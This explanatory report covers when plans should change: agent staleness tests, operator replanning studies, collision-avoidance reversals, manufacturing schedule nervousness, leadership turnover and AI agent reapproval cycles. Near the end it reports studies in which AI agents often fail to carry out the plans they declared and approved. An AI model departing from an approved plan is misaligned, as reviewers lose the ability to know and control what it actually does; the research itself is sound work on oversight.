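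**Staleness tests.** A staleness test estimates how much the world has changed since the agent made its plan. Zheng and colleagues use a weighted sum of four terms: elapsed time, the agent's own movement, changes in the objects and changes in the hazard. The agent makes a new plan when the sum reaches a threshold. An agent that used this test and followed a stored list of objects to rescue saved 40% of the value on average, compared with 25% for the best language model that planned one action at a time. Adding a second model that checked the current action in the background raised the agent's average to 44%. The comparison with one-action planning doesn't separate the effect of the test from that of the stored list.

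The weakness of such a score is that it measures how much has changed, which may have little to do with the plan. The object term gives each object of value $v$ a weight of $1 + \beta v$, then divides the total weight of the changed objects by the total weight of all objects. With $\beta = 1$, a target worth 5 and four other objects worth 1 each, the term is $6/14 = 0.43$ if only the target floats away, and $8/14 = 0.57$ if the other four shift slightly and the target stays where it was. If the threshold lies between these two values and the other terms are equal, the agent would keep going in the first case and replan in the second.

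A more precise test would record which facts each remaining step depends on, as causal links do in plan repair, and trigger replanning when one of those facts changes. It would still miss new opportunities, so the agent also needs a low-compute check for unusually good options, or a long fixed interval after which it reconsiders the plan anyway. Whatever triggers replanning, the agent can still compare the old plan with the new one and switch only if the new one is better by a set margin. Without that margin, noise can change the plan more often when the trigger is sensitive.

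## Changing plans while people are working with the machine

When a person and a machine work from the same plan, changing it also takes up the person's time. Suppose a robot brings parts to a worker who assembles kits. Three minutes into kit A, the planner switches to kit B without notifying the worker. The worker carries on for another minute until a part doesn't fit, then spends 20 seconds working out what happened and two minutes taking kit A apart. The change wasted 6 minutes and 20 seconds of the worker's time.

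An immediate alert would have saved the extra minute of work, and a clear explanation might have saved the 20 seconds. Letting the worker finish kit A would have saved the other five minutes, which no explanation could have done. The worker may also lose time later. If they no longer trust the robot and spend 5 seconds checking each of 60 deliveries, the checks take five minutes a shift, even on days when the plan never changes.

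| Cost to the person | What reduces it | What does little for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | an alert when the plan changes | a detailed explanation on a screen nobody is watching |
| Understanding it | showing what changed and why | a louder alert |
| Dropping work already begun | changing later, or changing only steps nobody has started | any explanation |
| Trusting the next plan less | fewer changes, and changes that turn out well | explaining a change the person thinks is wrong |

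### Operators prompted to replan

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested how often a planner should prompt a person to review a new schedule. In their simulation, one operator supervised a team of unmanned vehicles searching for targets. The planner could produce a new schedule within seconds, but the system prompted the operator to look at one only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The operator could accept, reject or edit the schedule, and could also replan without a prompt.

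Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse. If an operator takes 10 seconds to compare two schedules, prompts every 30 seconds take up a third of their time, and prompts every 120 seconds take up 8%. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly also did worse. Because they chose that pace themselves, it may have been a sign of difficulty as well as a cause of it.

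*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a follow-up experiment in which 29 operators could use a dial to set the interval between prompts, from 1 to 360 seconds, or to turn the prompts off. Each operator completed one 15-minute session with each of three starting intervals.

| Starting interval | Operators who changed it | Median of the average interval | Results |
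|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 17 of 29 | 30 s | fewest targets found, least time tracking them |
| 45 s | 16 of 29 | 45 s | most hostile targets destroyed |
| 120 s | 21 of 29 | 93 s | more targets found and more tracking than at 30 s |

The starting interval had no detectable effect on how often operators replanned or how busy they were, so extra replanning doesn't easily explain the poor results at 30 seconds. The prompts themselves may have hurt performance, since operators have to pause briefly even to ignore one. But performance did not correlate with the average interval operators set, and each session used a different scenario, so the cause remains uncertain.

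The best replanning rate also depends on the task. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that with more replanning the vehicles destroyed more targets but tracked targets less well. When operators started with prompts every 120 seconds, they typically shortened the interval. Clare and colleagues suggest they may have been bored.

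### When people disagree with the planner

*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that the planner frustrated about 35% of the participants in the first experiment. Some did not always understand what it was doing, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". An explanation can help people who don't understand the planner, but it may only make a disagreement about priorities clearer.

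Clare therefore let 30 operators change the planner's goals during a mission. When operators could combine several goals, they rated their performance and confidence highest and had more spare mental capacity. But neither mission performance nor workload differed significantly from that with a fixed planner. When operators could choose only one goal at a time, they did better on individual goals, such as finding new targets, but sometimes broke the rules of engagement, for example by destroying a target without permission.

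There is some evidence that people like a partner that suggests changes. Strenzke (2019), in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had eight German Army aviators fly simulated helicopter missions with and without an AI planner that could initiate changes to the plan. The aviators rated its advice more useful than hindering. Eight people are too few to establish whether the planner improved their performance, and Clare's results show that a system people prefer may not perform better.

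Losing some trust can be useful. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, found that people who often played computer games tended to trust an automated scheduler too much. When Clare primed gamers to trust it less, the system performed 10% better than with gamers primed to trust it more. Designers should therefore want people to trust a scheduler less after a bad plan, but not after a good plan that came at an inconvenient time.

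### Surprises from autopilots and robot arms

Airline pilots met these problems when autopilots began to change their own behaviour in flight. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied "automation surprises", in which an aircraft does something its crew did not expect even though the automation is working as designed. One cause is mode confusion, where the crew is wrong about which mode the autopilot is in. An autopilot can change mode without any input from the pilots, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. The cockpit display shows the new mode in a small label, but a pilot who isn't expecting a change may not notice it.

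A robot can announce its goal through the way it moves. The roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguish predictable motion, which is what people expect once they know the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets them work out the goal early. If two cups stand side by side, reaching straight for the right-hand one is predictable. Swinging the arm wide to the right is more legible, because a person can tell sooner which cup the robot will take. Legible motion also makes a change of goal easier to see. But if the planner hasn't yet settled on a cup, an early swing to the right is misleading, and the arm has further to come back if the planner then picks the left one. When two goals are nearly tied, the planner should choose between them before the robot makes a legible motion toward either.

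### Reversing a climb or a descent

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Sometimes it has to reverse its advice. A reversal may confuse pilots and make them hesitate to follow it, and the manoeuvre also takes time.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, when TCAS issues an advisory to descend at the same rate. TCAS assumes that a pilot takes 5 seconds to respond to an advisory and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity. If the same holds for this reversal, the aircraft rises another 125 feet before the pilot responds, and takes about 16 seconds to return to the altitude where it received the advisory. If the other aircraft is 10 seconds away, flying level and 200 feet higher, the first aircraft will pass 50 feet above it by continuing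 to climb or 50 feet below it by reversing. The reversal therefore adds no separation, and 50 feet is much too close.

Refusing to reverse an instruction can be worse than reversing it. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, on the instructions of an air traffic controller, while the second followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the TCAS logic did not allow the reversal that was needed. TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected that one aircraft was not complying and told the other to climb. Engineers later modified the logic to deal with this situation.

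The system designed to replace TCAS, ACAS X, weighs these dangers by assigning a cost to each. A near collision has a very large cost and an advisory a small one, and reversing or strengthening an advisory adds a further cost. The optimiser works backwards from the moment of a possible collision:

$$J_t(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} J_{t+1}(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, including the advisory in force, $a$ is the next advisory, $c$ is its immediate cost, and $P$ is the probability that the situation becomes $s'$ one step later. The optimiser stores the results in a table, and the aircraft looks up the best advisory once a second.

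Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision and 100 for a reversal. If the risk of a near collision is 3% with the current advisory and 1% after a reversal, keeping the advisory has an expected penalty of 300 and reversing it has one of $100 + 100 = 200$, so the system reverses. If the risk with the current advisory is only 1.5%, keeping it has an expected penalty of 150, so the system keeps it. With these penalties, the system reverses only if doing so reduces the risk by more than one percentage point.

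The penalty also affects when the system issues its first advisory. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it may be unclear which will end up higher. Suppose an immediate advisory has an even chance of needing a reversal, which adds an expected penalty of 50. Waiting a few seconds avoids this but raises the risk of a near collision by 0.2 percentage points, which adds 20, so waiting is better. Kochenderfer and colleagues found this kind of delay in the optimised advice, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

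The developers needed several attempts to set the right penalty for reversals. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that the first of nine versions issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any second reversal. The final version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS, and its estimated collision risk was 59% lower.

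An infinite cost on a second reversal would block it even when it was needed. It should also make the optimiser more selective about the first, since the system cannot undo it. Allowing only one reversal makes sense if pilots can't follow several in quick succession, but the simulations used a standard model of pilot response and counted reversals, so they did not measure whether pilots would be confused.

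Holland and colleagues accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created a new danger. Otherwise, the system should have given different advice at the start. To avoid contradictory advice, they also had the system begin with the least disruptive safe advisory, such as levelling off, and strengthen it if necessary. Strengthening was 6% more common than with TCAS, but pilots can follow an instruction to do more in the same direction more easily than an instruction to do the opposite.

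### Passing on a change

**Batch minor changes.** Suppose each interruption takes $F$ seconds of a worker's attention, minor changes arrive at a rate of $r$ per second, and each second that a change waits wastes $w$ seconds of work. If the system passes on the changes every $T$ seconds, the average loss per second and the best interval are

$$\frac{F}{T} + \frac{rwT}{2}, \qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2F}{rw}}$$

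With $F = 10$, one change every 30 seconds and $w = 0.02$, the best interval between announcements is about three minutes. The worker then loses about 7 minutes an hour, compared with 20 if the system announces each change immediately. An urgent change has a much larger $w$ and should go out right away.

The machine should announce changes before a handover point, which is a moment when the worker would stop and look for the next instruction anyway, such as the end of a kit. If the worker needs 20 seconds to read and understand a change, the notice should appear at least 20 seconds before the next kit starts.

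*Iterative Motion Planning in Multi-agent Systems with Opportunistic Communication under Disturbance* (Thelasingha, Julius and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule for teams of robots. Some of the drones in these teams can receive a new plan only at certain meeting points. When the planner revises the team's plan, for each absent drone it changes only the steps after that drone's next meeting point. The paper proves that the team will complete its tasks if the tasks don't change again and every robot carries out its plan perfectly. A person may also forget or misread an instruction, so a planner that works with people should check that they have received the new plan before relying on them to follow it.

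**The machine should show what changed and why.** A worker can take in "kit B next, because the part for kit C is late" much faster than a new list of twenty jobs. Seeing the reason also helps the worker spot a mistake, such as a part listed as late that has already arrived. Frequent changes can still do harm, though. The operators in Clare and colleagues' experiment had a screen that compared the new schedule with the old one, but they did worse when the prompts started at 30 seconds.

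**A planner should protect steps that a person has begun.** When the robot's planner switched kits, the worker needed only one more minute to finish kit A, and abandoning it wasted five minutes of work. The planner should have waited unless delaying kit B by one minute would have wasted more than that. Its objective can include a penalty for abandoning a started step, based on the work that would be lost. This is more precise than the fixed bonus that kept drones on their targets. The work should still stop at once if there is a warning that kit A contains a dangerous part.

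## Keeping plans steady in factories, firms and governments

In a factory, one change of plan can interrupt many people because departments and suppliers all work from the same schedule. Many manufacturers use material requirements planning (MRP), software that starts from a schedule for the finished product and works back to orders for its parts, then for the parts of those parts, and so on. Production planners use the term "schedule nervousness" when a small change to the product schedule causes large changes to the orders for parts. Bregni, D'Avino and Schiraldi trace the term to Daniel Steele in 1975.

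### How one forecast can move an order

Suppose a firm makes bicycles in batches. Each batch costs 100 to set up, whatever its size, and each bicycle costs 1 a week to store. The forecasts for the next four weeks are 40, 60, 30 and 28 bicycles. The cheapest plan is to make 40 this week and 118 next week, which costs 200 for two set-ups and 86 for storage. Then the forecast for week 4 rises from 28 to 32.

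| Plan | Made this week | Made later | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast, best plan | 40 | 118 in week 2 | 286 |
| New forecast, best plan | 100 | 62 in week 3 | 292 |
| New forecast, old timing | 40 | 122 in week 2 | 294 |

Under the new best plan, the factory makes 100 bicycles this week instead of 40, which saves 2. If the supplier has delivered 40 frames, the factory is now 60 short because customers may want 4 more bicycles in three weeks. The frame maker also has set-up costs, so it may move its own batches in response. *Sources and Propagation of Schedule Volatility in an MRP System* (Greenwood, 2001) compares parts schedules at the aerospace manufacturer Hamilton Sundstrand and describes how batching rules can amplify changes in this way.

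The two plans cost nearly the same, but the Wagner–Whitin method always picks the cheapest schedule, so a small change in its inputs can make it switch from one plan to the other. *Less Nervous MRP Systems* (Carlson, Jucker and Kropp, 1979) reports that firms often gave this sensitivity as their reason for not using the method.

A schedule can also change when every forecast stays the same. Suppose the forecast for week 4 had stayed at 28 and the firm had made its first 40 bicycles. A week later, week 5 enters the plan with a demand of 40. Making 118 now, as planned, and 40 in week 5 would cost 286, while making 90 now and 68 in week 4 would cost 270. Moving the planning window forward has changed an order that was due immediately, although this time the change saves 16.

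### What freezing and other remedies cost

Blackburn, Kropp and Millen (1986), in *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*, simulated five remedies for changes that come from the moving window. The bicycle factory shows how they differ:

| Remedy | Effect in the bicycle factory |
|---|---|
| Charge 10 for changing the current order | blocks the change that saves 2 and allows the one that saves 16 |
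| Freeze the current order | blocks both changes |
| Keep 4 spare bicycles | covers the higher forecast for 4 a week, but has no effect on the moving window |
| Order parts only as each week's production needs them | keeps parts batches from adding to the change, but means more set-ups and leaves the bicycle schedule as nervous as before |
| Forecast week 5 from the start | makes 130 now and 68 in week 4, so the higher forecast adds only 4 to the second batch |

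The simulations varied the batching method, the length of the planning window, the set-up and storage costs, and the structure of the product. Under most conditions, charging for changes and freezing the schedule gave the best results. Spare stock and ordering parts week by week were not worth their cost. Blackburn and colleagues did not simulate uncertain demand or late deliveries, which are the usual reasons for keeping spare stock.

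*Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* (Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu, 1987) examined how much of a production schedule to freeze. In its simulations, freezing up to half the planning window only marginally affected production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions. The gain in stability can be large. With weekly replanning and an eight-week window, a planner can revise each week's production seven times before it starts, but only three times if the nearest four weeks are frozen.

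Freezing a set number of orders worked better in these simulations than freezing a set number of weeks. Freezing one order would fix only the 40 bicycles due now, whereas freezing two weeks would also fix the batch of 118. If the forecast for week 4 then rose by 4, the firm would have to start another batch in week 4, at a cost of 100. If it needs a batch in week 5 anyway, it can start that batch a week early and lose only the 40 it pays to store the 40 bicycles meant for week 5.

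Freezing costs more when demand is hard to predict. *Alternative approaches for reducing schedule instability in multistage manufacturing under demand uncertainty* (1995), which compares freezing with spare stock, notes that earlier studies had almost always assumed known demand and products with a single level of parts. The finding that half the window can be frozen at almost no cost is therefore a weak guide for a firm whose customers often change their minds.

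### Why a new leader drops an old plan

Firms and governments often reverse their plans after a change of leader. The old plan may have been failing, and the leader who chose it would not admit it. The new leader may want something different, such as faster growth or schools in other districts. Or the reversal may be wasteful because it abandons a sound, half-finished plan and benefits nobody who depended on it.

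A count of reversals after leadership changes cannot show whether the change of leader caused them. Suppose a company buys a rival and the purchase loses money. The board dismisses the chief executive over the losses, and the company then sells the rival for the same reason. The old chief executive might have sold it too. Researchers therefore look for leaders who left for reasons unrelated to their plans.

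Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firms Investment Decisions*, found that when management changed, firms became more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. The increase was about the same whether the CEO retired at about 65 or resigned, so it was not just a result of boards dismissing people for bad purchases. But the study had only ten sales after a change of leader.

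Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013), in *CEO Investment Cycles*, repeated the test on 5,420 chief executives who took office at 2,991 American companies between 1980 and 2009. In the year after a change, 21.2% of firms disinvested by selling assets or discontinuing operations, and the share had fallen to 13.7% by the new leader's eighth year. In 497 cases where the previous chief executive had left because of death, illness or retirement, the share fell from 27% to 13%. With other characteristics of the firm and the chief executive held constant, firms were 3.2 percentage points more likely to disinvest during a leader's first three years than later, and 5 points more likely if the board had forced out the predecessor.

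The kinds of divisions that new leaders closed support the first explanation. Most of the extra closures were of divisions that the previous chief executive had set up and whose operating results were in the bottom 10%. New leaders closed fewer of these divisions if they had belonged to the old management, or if the old management was still strongly represented on the board. Pan and colleagues see this as reluctance to admit a mistake. The pattern also fits a difference in preferences, since an insider may share the predecessor's faith in a division that is losing money.

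Another doubt is that about 400 of the 497 departures were retirements, and a firm may choose when a leader retires but not when one dies. A poor division might also have recovered if the firm had kept it. The results show that new leaders tend to drop their predecessors' weakest projects, but not how much the firms gained from it.

Spanish town halls provide cleaner evidence that leaders avoid admitting their own failures. In *Government Turnover and External Financial Assistance*, Abad, Bermejo and colleagues studied 4,000 municipalities that ran short of credit after the Great Recession. The national government offered loans, but taking one publicly revealed how badly the town had managed its money. In close elections, newly elected leaders were 30 percentage points more likely than re-elected ones to accept. Because chance largely decides close elections, both groups' towns should have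 been in similar financial trouble, but only the re-elected leaders would be held responsible for it.

The reason for a departure matters because a failing strategy may cause both a chief executive's dismissal and the change of strategy that follows. Cheng and Morales-Solis (2026), in *Caretakers or Change Agents*, found that even interim chief executives can make major strategic changes, especially when the board has dismissed their predecessor for poor performance. A quick reversal can also be a mistake. Roddel (2026), in *Rushing a major strategy announcement can be a mistake for new CEOs*, reports research on new leaders who present a big strategy too soon, while financial analysts are still uncertain about them.

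Such moments are common. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counts 168 new chief executives at large, medium-sized and smaller listed American companies in 2025, the most since 2010. Chief executives stay 8.5 years on average, so a company spends about a third of its time in the three-year period when Pan and colleagues found most disinvestment.

### Half-built schools and replaced headteachers

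Public projects can stop halfway even when the same people stay in office. *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects* (Williams, 2017) uses a database of more than 14,000 small projects in Ghana, such as schools and latrines. About a third of the projects that started were never completed, and they used up nearly a fifth of local government investment. If all projects were of similar size, an unfinished project would have used, on average, about half as much money as a finished one.

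Williams blames the unfinished projects on the way local politicians make decisions together, rather than on corrupt contractors who take the money and leave. *Unfinished development projects in Ghana*, a summary of the research by the Blavatnik School of Government, reports that on most unfinished projects the contractors had done more work than the government had paid for. Suppose villages A, B and C each want a school, and a school takes two years of the council's budget. The councillors for A and B vote to start A's school in the first year, those for B and C vote to start B's in the second, and those for C and A vote to start C's in the third. After three years the council has three half-built schools. The council as a whole is time-inconsistent even though no councillor has changed their mind.

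These reversals are hard to defend as corrections, since voters and politicians both wanted the buildings and a half-built school is useless. Williams could test several explanations against the data, but the projects did not stop at random, so the evidence that collective decisions caused the stoppages is weaker than an experiment would provide. A change of government can add to the problem, and reforms that need a long time rarely get it. *Competitive clientelism and the politics of core public sector reform in Ghana* (Appiah and Abdulai, 2017) describes how new ruling coalitions remove officials linked to their predecessors and set up duplicate institutions.

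Close mayoral elections in Brazil provide something closer to an experiment. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower where a new party took over. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences in the calculations.

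A 2018 version by Akhtari and colleagues covers the elections of 2008 and 2012 in more detail, with samples of 2,500 and 3,114 municipalities. A year after the election, a new party had raised the replacement rate by 28 percentage points for headteachers and 11 points for teachers. The loss in test scores was about a third of the gain from some of the most successful education programmes, such as smaller classes. The loss lasted up to three years, by which time the next election was due.

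Schools in the same towns but outside the mayor's control showed no such effect, so a local recession or crime wave cannot explain the results. A funding cut cannot explain them either, because the share of the budget spent on education briefly rose. Scores fell whether the winning party was on the left or the right, which is evidence against ideology as the cause. New headteachers had less experience, and staff reported fewer school programmes, less training and less collaboration. The change hurt pupils, but it may still have served the winning party if the party wanted to give jobs to its supporters.

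The outgoing government may have caused some of that disruption. Toral (2024) argues in *Turnover* that governments that lose an election also reshuffle officials before they leave, which disrupts services.

At the national level, new governments seem to do more good than harm. Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025), in *Electoral Turnovers*, applied the same method to 2,488 national elections held between 1946 and 2018. When the incumbent narrowly lost, an overall index of the country's economy, human development and quality of democracy improved by 0.28 standard deviations over roughly the next four years, relative to countries where the incumbent narrowly won. The largest improvements were in trade and inflation, not growth, and perceived corruption fell.

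The two results need not conflict. The figures 0.28 and 0.08 can't be usefully compared, because the first is in standard deviations of a country's performance and the second is in standard deviations of pupils' test scores. Marx and colleagues also found no sign that a change of national government made the civil service worse, whereas in Brazil the new mayors replaced the people who ran the schools. Replacing the leader may therefore help if the staff who carry out the work stay in place, though neither study tested this directly.

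### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the opposite error. A manager puts more money into a failing plan because they have already put money or reputation into it. Suppose a firm has spent 60 on a new product. Finishing it will cost another 30 and earn 20, so stopping now avoids a further loss of 10. But if admitting the mistake would hurt the manager's career as much as a loss of 15, the manager will carry on. A successor, who has no mistake to admit, will stop.

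Past spending is no reason to cancel a plan, either. Suppose a council has spent 60 on a school that needs another 40 and will be worth 70 when it opens. At a total cost of 100, the school was a mistake from the start, but finishing it now gains 30. A new council that cancels it to correct its predecessors' mistake raises the total loss from 30 to 60. In both cases, the right comparison is between the remaining cost and the value of the finished project.

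Pan and colleagues suggest that replacing managers regularly could help firms correct mistakes that the managers won't admit. They also found that chief executives tend to invest more the longer they stay. The investment rate was 6 to 8 percentage points lower in their first three years than later, and the median rate was 24%. The stock market's reaction to acquisitions worsened with tenure and eventually turned negative, especially as chief executives gained influence over the board, so a new leader who corrects a predecessor's mistakes may still make new ones later.

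Regularly replacing people means losing experience, as happened in the Brazilian schools. A firm can get some of the benefit of replacement without that loss by having someone who did not choose a project decide whether it continues. This person needs the same figures for remaining cost and value as the project's author, or they may cancel sound projects because they don't understand them.

### Binding future leaders

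Four common arrangements protect a plan from the people who take over later, at the risk of keeping it when it should end.

| Arrangement | How it protects the plan | How it can fail | Loss when circumstances change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen period | nobody may change the nearest orders | managers grant exceptions to favoured customers | the firm makes goods that a customer has cancelled |
| Multi-year budget | a project keeps its money beyond the next annual vote | a later government repeals the budget | money stays with a project that has lost its purpose |
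| Staggered terms | only some seats on a council or board change at a time | a thin majority can flip at every election | voters or shareholders take longer to remove people who back a failing plan |
| Contract | cancelling means paying a fee or damages | the other side cannot enforce it | the buyer pays for unwanted work or pays to get out |

If a customer cancels the 60 bicycles due in week 2 after the firm has frozen its batch, the firm still makes them and pays 60 a week to store them until someone else wants them. A frozen period limits this kind of loss because it ends within weeks, whereas a four-year budget can waste money for years.

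Staggered terms delay the effect of a large swing in opinion. If three of nine council seats come up each year, a party that starts with none needs two elections to win a majority. But if the council is split five to four, one seat changing hands can reverse its plans in any year. If all nine members were elected together every three years, elections could reverse plans only that often. Overlapping terms on company boards may also have a drawback. Pan and colleagues found that new chief executives closed fewer of the old management's worst divisions where that management kept a strong presence.

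A legal protection may not cover what is actually disrupted. About two-thirds of Brazilian municipal teachers had passed an exam and held secure jobs, but the town could still transfer them to another school, so tenure protected their pay but not the school's staffing. School funding was harder to disrupt because most of it came from a federal fund that paid a fixed rate per pupil. In Ghana, contractors who had not been fully paid for their work still could not get the councils to finish the projects.

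Whether to bind a future council depends on how often it would drop a good plan and how often the plan will stop being good. Suppose a half-built school needs another 20 and will be worth 50. Abandoning it loses 30. If the families move away, the school will be worth only 5, and finishing it wastes 15. Suppose also that a council that is free to choose drops a third of its good projects and all of its useless ones. With a probability $p$ that the families leave, a binding promise to finish is better on average if

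$$(1-p)\times\tfrac13\times 30 > 15p$$

which holds for any $p$ below 40%. At 10%, the promise prevents an average loss of 9 and causes one of 1.5.

A promise that allows cancellation on set terms works better than either. A cancellation fee of 5 would still let the council drop the useless school, since stopping saves 15. It would also deter the council from dropping the good one for a political advantage worth less than 5, much as a margin keeps a robot from changing goals over a small difference. Alternatively, the contract could allow cancellation only if enrolment falls below a set number. That works best if someone other than the council counts the pupils.

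## Reapproving an AI agent's plan without making it erratic

A council that votes every year on which school to build can end up with three half-built schools. An AI agent could likewise leave work unfinished if someone has to approve its plan again every day. A reapproval cycle is a recurring point at which a person or another system must approve the plan before work continues.

Suppose an agent has five days to move a firm's customer records into a new database. On Monday a manager approves a plan to move them country by country. On Tuesday the agent has to submit a plan again, and it writes a new one that moves them by year of purchase. A different manager finds nothing wrong with it and approves it. The new plan also takes five days, so the finishing date slips from Friday to Saturday. The records from the two countries that the agent moved on Monday don't fit the new layout, so the agent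 has to move them again.

The evidence for the links in this chain is uneven:

| Link | What researchers have tested | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a different plan each time | agents vary the order of their actions when they repeat a task from the start | that they vary as much when they can see the old plan |
| Reviewers decide differently | people and an automated reviewer disagreed about dangerous commands | that reviewers disagree as much about whole plans |
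| The horizon restarts | a robot controller kept postponing its arrival because every replan reset its deadline | that a daily approval does the same to an AI agent |
| The agent leaves half-finished work behind | Paglieri and colleagues' agents backtracked most when they planned at every step | that reapproval makes agents abandon useful work |

None of these tests covered the whole chain, so it is also an inference that reapproval makes agents erratic.

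### Four intervals in a row

Suppose an agent has two equally good plans for a task. Either plan takes four consecutive intervals of work, and switching means starting again. If a review before each interval picks one of the plans at random, the task takes 15 intervals on average. If reviews come twice as often, the agent needs eight half-intervals in a row on the same plan, and the average rises to 127.5 of the original intervals.

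More generally, let $p$ be the chance that a review changes the plan, and $n$ the number of consecutive periods between reviews that the task needs. The first period on any plan always counts, and the plan then has to survive $n-1$ reviews in a row. The average number of periods is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)^{-(n-1)} - 1}{p}$$

With one review per interval, $n = 4$. With two, $n = 8$ and each period lasts half an interval.

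| Chance that a review changes the plan | Intervals needed, one review per interval | Intervals needed, two reviews per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 127.5 |
| 20% | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 0% | 4 | 4 |

Redrawing the plan causes the harm, and more frequent reviews multiply it. When reviews rarely change the plan, doubling their number only halves the interval between them.

The second column also assumes that the chance of a change at each review doesn't depend on how often reviews take place. That is reasonable if the agent draws up a new plan each time. If the plan changes only in response to news, doubling the number of reviews halves the news that arrives between them. A 5% chance of a change then becomes 2.5%, and the task takes 4.4 intervals instead of 4.8.

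Reviewers can cause the same trouble even if the agent is perfectly consistent. If two reviewers take turns and each insists on a different plan, the task never finishes. However, the loss is smaller than the model predicts in any task where work done under one plan still counts under the other.

### How much agents vary between runs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents vary when the task stays the same. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Where a model allowed it, they switched off random sampling, so the remaining differences came from sources such as rounding errors and varying server load.

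Their score for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

$$(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent solves task $t$. An agent that solves every task in four runs out of five scores 0.36. One that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others scores 1, although both succeed 80% of the time. Scores were low for all the models, including the newest, which date from mid-2026.

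The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file, edits it and runs a test, then on the next run edits the file before opening it. The two runs match perfectly by type but only 50% by order, because two of the four steps must change to turn one sequence into the other. In a task like the database move, a new order can be enough to waste finished work.

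Better models may not solve this. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Many models also did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, so two managers who phrase the same request differently could add more variation.

In all these runs the agent started without a plan. That is a fair test of an agent that must write a new plan at every review, but an agent that begins with the approved plan in its instructions may vary much less.

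Long tasks seem to make the problem worse. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which stays the same across runs, and variance, which changes. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. This held even for repeated runs of the same programming task. Runs with more actions than usual scored about the same on average as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

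Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as its total error falls. If a model cuts its bias from 30 points to 5 and its variance from 10 to 5, the share due to variance doubles from 25% to 50% while total error falls by three-quarters. The study also used models from 2025 and measured their results, not their plans.

Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number. Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for actions in the world, which an agent usually can't undo. But an agent can draft several plans before it starts work, and a reviewer can choose among them. The best time to do this is at the first approval, when there is no finished work to lose.

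### Whether agents carry out the plan they submitted

Approving a plan is of limited use if the agent doesn't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans for web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks. The models then chose one action at a time, as usual, with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

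Agents kept to the structure of their plans in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They kept to longer plans less often. On one web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans, 39% of those with four or five steps and 10% of those with eight to ten.

A departure from the plan isn't always a mistake, since the agent may have found that a step was unnecessary. But Oota and colleagues also tested programs that made the agent follow the kind of plan it had chosen, and success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the programming tasks. Enforcement may not account for the whole rise, because the best method on the household tasks tried several plans separately and kept the best result. An agent can do that in a simulator but not in a firm's only customer database.

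Before reapproving a plan, the reviewer needs to compare the approved plan with the log of what the agent did, as well as comparing Tuesday's plan with Monday's. The two plans could be identical while the agent does something that neither plan includes. The results for short plans suggest asking for approval of a few main steps instead of thirty, though nobody has shown that shortening the plan for a given task makes an agent follow it more closely.

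### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the single actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests.

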